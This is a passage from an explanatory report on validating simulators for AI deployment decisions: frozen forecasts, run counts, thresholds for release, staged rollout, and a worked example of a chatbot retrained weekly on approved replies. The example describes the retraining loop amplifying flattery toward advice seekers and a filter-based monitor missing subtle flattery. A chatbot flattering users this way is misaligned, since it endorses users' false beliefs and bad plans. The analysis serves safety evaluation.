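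If the simulator can match each pattern separately but no single group of settings matches them all, more tuning probably won't help, because the mechanism is wrong. The developers should also leave one pattern out of the tuning and check whether the simulator predicts it.

### Forecasting a real change

A simulator that matches past data may still fail to predict the effect of doing something new. To test whether it can, developers choose a real change similar to the one they are deciding about, forecast its results, freeze the forecast and then make the change. If they don't freeze the forecast, they can easily adjust the simulator afterwards and believe it would have been right all along. Keeping later information out of a forecast can be difficult even for a careful team. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts included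 a software update that came after the model's release.

A forecast should give ranges, and it should be more accurate than a simple baseline such as "nothing will change". If the developers give 90 percent ranges for ten independent outcomes, about nine outcomes should fall inside their ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated, six or fewer would do so only about 1.3 percent of the time, so such a result strongly suggests the simulator is biased or overconfident. The simulator may still help identify what could go wrong, but its forecasts should not count as evidence that a release is safe.

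An ordinary A/B test is a poor check on a loop that includes retraining. If ratings from both groups go into one shared model, the loop affects both groups, so comparing them hides its effect. Each group needs its own model, retrained only on that group's data.

### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs in 5 percent of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 20 runs is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs.

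If $n$ independent runs produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1 percent, and one failure in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6 percent. Reducing the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

A run here means a simulation of a whole deployment. One run with a million users provides a lot of information about individual users, but only one observation of whether the platform locks in.

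These limits also hold only inside the simulator. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator lacks an important mechanism, and that the real failure probability would then be 20 percent. The overall probability of failure is

$$0.9\,p+0.1\times0.2=0.9\,p+0.02.$$

After 300 clean runs, this is at most 2.9 percent. Another 29,700 would lower it only to about 2 percent, so the developers would do better to look for the missing mechanism instead.

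### Does reassurance need stronger evidence than a warning?

Many people would require stronger validation when a simulator is used to argue that a system is safe than when it is used to argue that the system could cause harm. One simulated failure is enough to show that a mechanism can cause harm, whereas a claim of safety has to cover every mechanism. The developer often builds the simulator and profits from the release, so it is tempted to keep adjusting the simulator until the system passes. A mistaken release may also do permanent damage, while a mistaken delay is usually temporary.

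It is also easy to make a simulator predict disaster. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeler can make almost any product fail in simulation, and the average-skill model of AI adoption predicted lock-in where individual skills would have prevented it. Holding back a useful system hurts people too, especially if the version already in use is worse.

Both arguments are right in some cases, and a small calculation shows which. Let $B$ be the benefit of releasing a safe system and $H$ the harm of releasing one that fails, with zero for not releasing. Release is worthwhile if the probability of failure is below

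$$\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm from a failure is 99 times the benefit of a safe release, release is justified only when the probability of failure is below 1 percent. Developers who initially estimate a 10 percent chance of failure would therefore hold the system back even without a warning from the simulator. To justify release, a simulator run that finds no problem must be at least 11 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Even a simulator that passes every safe system would have to flag about 91 percent of unsafe ones to meet that requirement.

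If the harm only equals the benefit, the threshold is 50 percent. With the same 10 percent estimate that the system is unsafe, release is the default, and a warning must be at least nine times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one to stop it. Reassurance therefore needs stronger evidence when failure would be catastrophic or permanent and nobody has good prior reasons to expect safety, but not in every case.

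Decision-makers can also match their response to how well the simulator has been tested. A weak warning is enough to justify taking a measurement that requires little effort or slowing a rollout by a month, but a permanent ban needs a simulator that has passed much harder tests.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a small share of users, checks the results and then expands access. This replaces simulated reactions with real ones, and each stage tests the forecast for the next. After full release, monitoring continues to compare forecasts with real results. For example, the European Commission requires makers of automated cars to report serious collisions without delay and to show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before approval.

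However, a feedback loop that is harmless in every early stage of a release can still cause harm at full scale. In the chatbot model of Qiu and colleagues, beliefs stop converging on the truth when $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 1. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 users at full release and both trust weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are 0.02. The expression is about 0.04 when 1 percent of those users have the chatbot and 0.4 when 10 percent do, so both stages look fine. It passes 1 at about 25 percent and reaches about 4 at full release. A stage can also be falsely reassuring if it ends before users have had time to adapt.

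Staged release also depends on being able to reverse a deployment's effects. A developer can restore an earlier model in minutes, but that doesn't undo the changes in its users. In the average-skill model of AI adoption, a small rise in AI's benefit can trigger widespread use that only a much larger fall in benefit reverses. On X, the accounts that people began to follow under the algorithm would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order. Text that a chatbot has put on the web can enter other companies' training data, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In these cases, monitoring may detect a failure accurately but too late to undo its effects.

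Developers can prepare for this by keeping old models and data and by leaving some users out of the change. They can also test the reversal by switching the system on and then off for a small group and checking whether those people return to where they started.

### A chatbot that retrains every week on user ratings

Suppose a company is deciding whether to retrain its chatbot every week for a year on the replies that users approved. It worries this will increase flattery, meaning replies that endorse a user's false belief or bad plan, which now make up 2 percent of all replies. The company will not start retraining if flattery is likely to exceed 10 percent of replies to any group that makes up at least 5 percent of users.

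Assume that each new version flatters as often as the approved replies did. The odds of flattery then change every week by

$$\text{odds}_{t+1}=\text{odds}_t\times\frac{\text{approval rate of flattering replies}}{\text{approval rate of honest replies}}.$$

If users approve of both equally, the correct result is known. Flattery should average 2 percent across runs, regardless of their length.

Real users approve of 60 percent of honest replies and 58 percent of flattering ones. In a simulator with one average user, flattery therefore fades away. But suppose the 10 percent of users who mainly want personal advice approve of 66 percent of flattering replies, and that the chatbot can recognise such conversations. Restoring this difference changes the result:

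| Week | Average-user simulator | Advice seekers | Everyone else | All users combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 0.9% | 17% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 52 | 0.3% | 74% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

Flattery toward advice seekers passes the 10 percent limit in week 18. The overall rate of flattery is lower in week 12 than at the start, so a company that monitored only that rate would think retraining was working.

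Chance matters less at full scale. If the company trains on 100,000 approved replies a week, about 200 of them are flattering replies to advice seekers, and random variation typically moves the date of failure by about two weeks. People may also tire of flattery, and this nonlinear response could limit its growth. If advice seekers' approval of flattery falls by 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in its frequency, flattery levels off at 22 percent, which is still too high to change the decision.

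If advice seekers never tire of flattery, it reaches the limit within a year in the simulator when they approve of more than about 62 percent of flattering replies, compared with 60 percent of honest ones. The company therefore needs to measure whether the approval rates differ by as little as two percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 4,700 rated flattering replies, or 14 weeks of the company's existing logs. This is only a rough check, because the conversations that attract flattery may differ in other ways. The simulator should also reproduce the overall approval rate, the approval rates in each group and the rate at which each group leaves.

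The company can now test a forecast in a pilot with its own separately retrained model. A pilot with 1 percent of users would be too small because it would contain only about two approved flattering replies to advice seekers each week. If a model that sees no flattery in training stops producing it, flattery would disappear by chance in about two-thirds of such pilots. With 10 percent of users, it would disappear by chance in only about 2 percent of pilots. Before the larger pilot, the company commits to a forecast that flattery toward advice seekers will be between 2 and 12 percent in week 12. The average-user simulator predicts between 0.8 and 2 percent.

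Suppose the pilot finds 5 percent. The average-user simulator has failed, and the company should not switch on retraining in its present form. It adds a filter that removes flattering replies before training. Three hundred simulated years with a perfect filter produce no failures, which suggests a risk of at most about 1 percent if the real filter also works perfectly. If one-fifth of flattering replies are subtle enough to fool the filter, those replies keep multiplying, and the company reaches the limit in week 35 instead of week 18. If the company also uses this filter to monitor flattery, it will detect no flattery.

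The company therefore needs human reviewers to check a sample of advice conversations. The odds of a flattering reply grow by 10 percent a week, so if the company takes four weeks to respond, it has to act by the time the flattery rate reaches 7 percent. With 1,000 reviewed replies a week, the measured rate can be off by about 1.6 points, so 5 percent is a safer alarm level.

Before expanding the pilot, the company should also return some users to the old model and check whether they still approve of 60 percent of honest replies. If months of flattery have lowered that figure to 55 percent among advice seekers, going back to the old model does not restore the original feedback loop, and retraining again without a filter would reach the limit in week 10.
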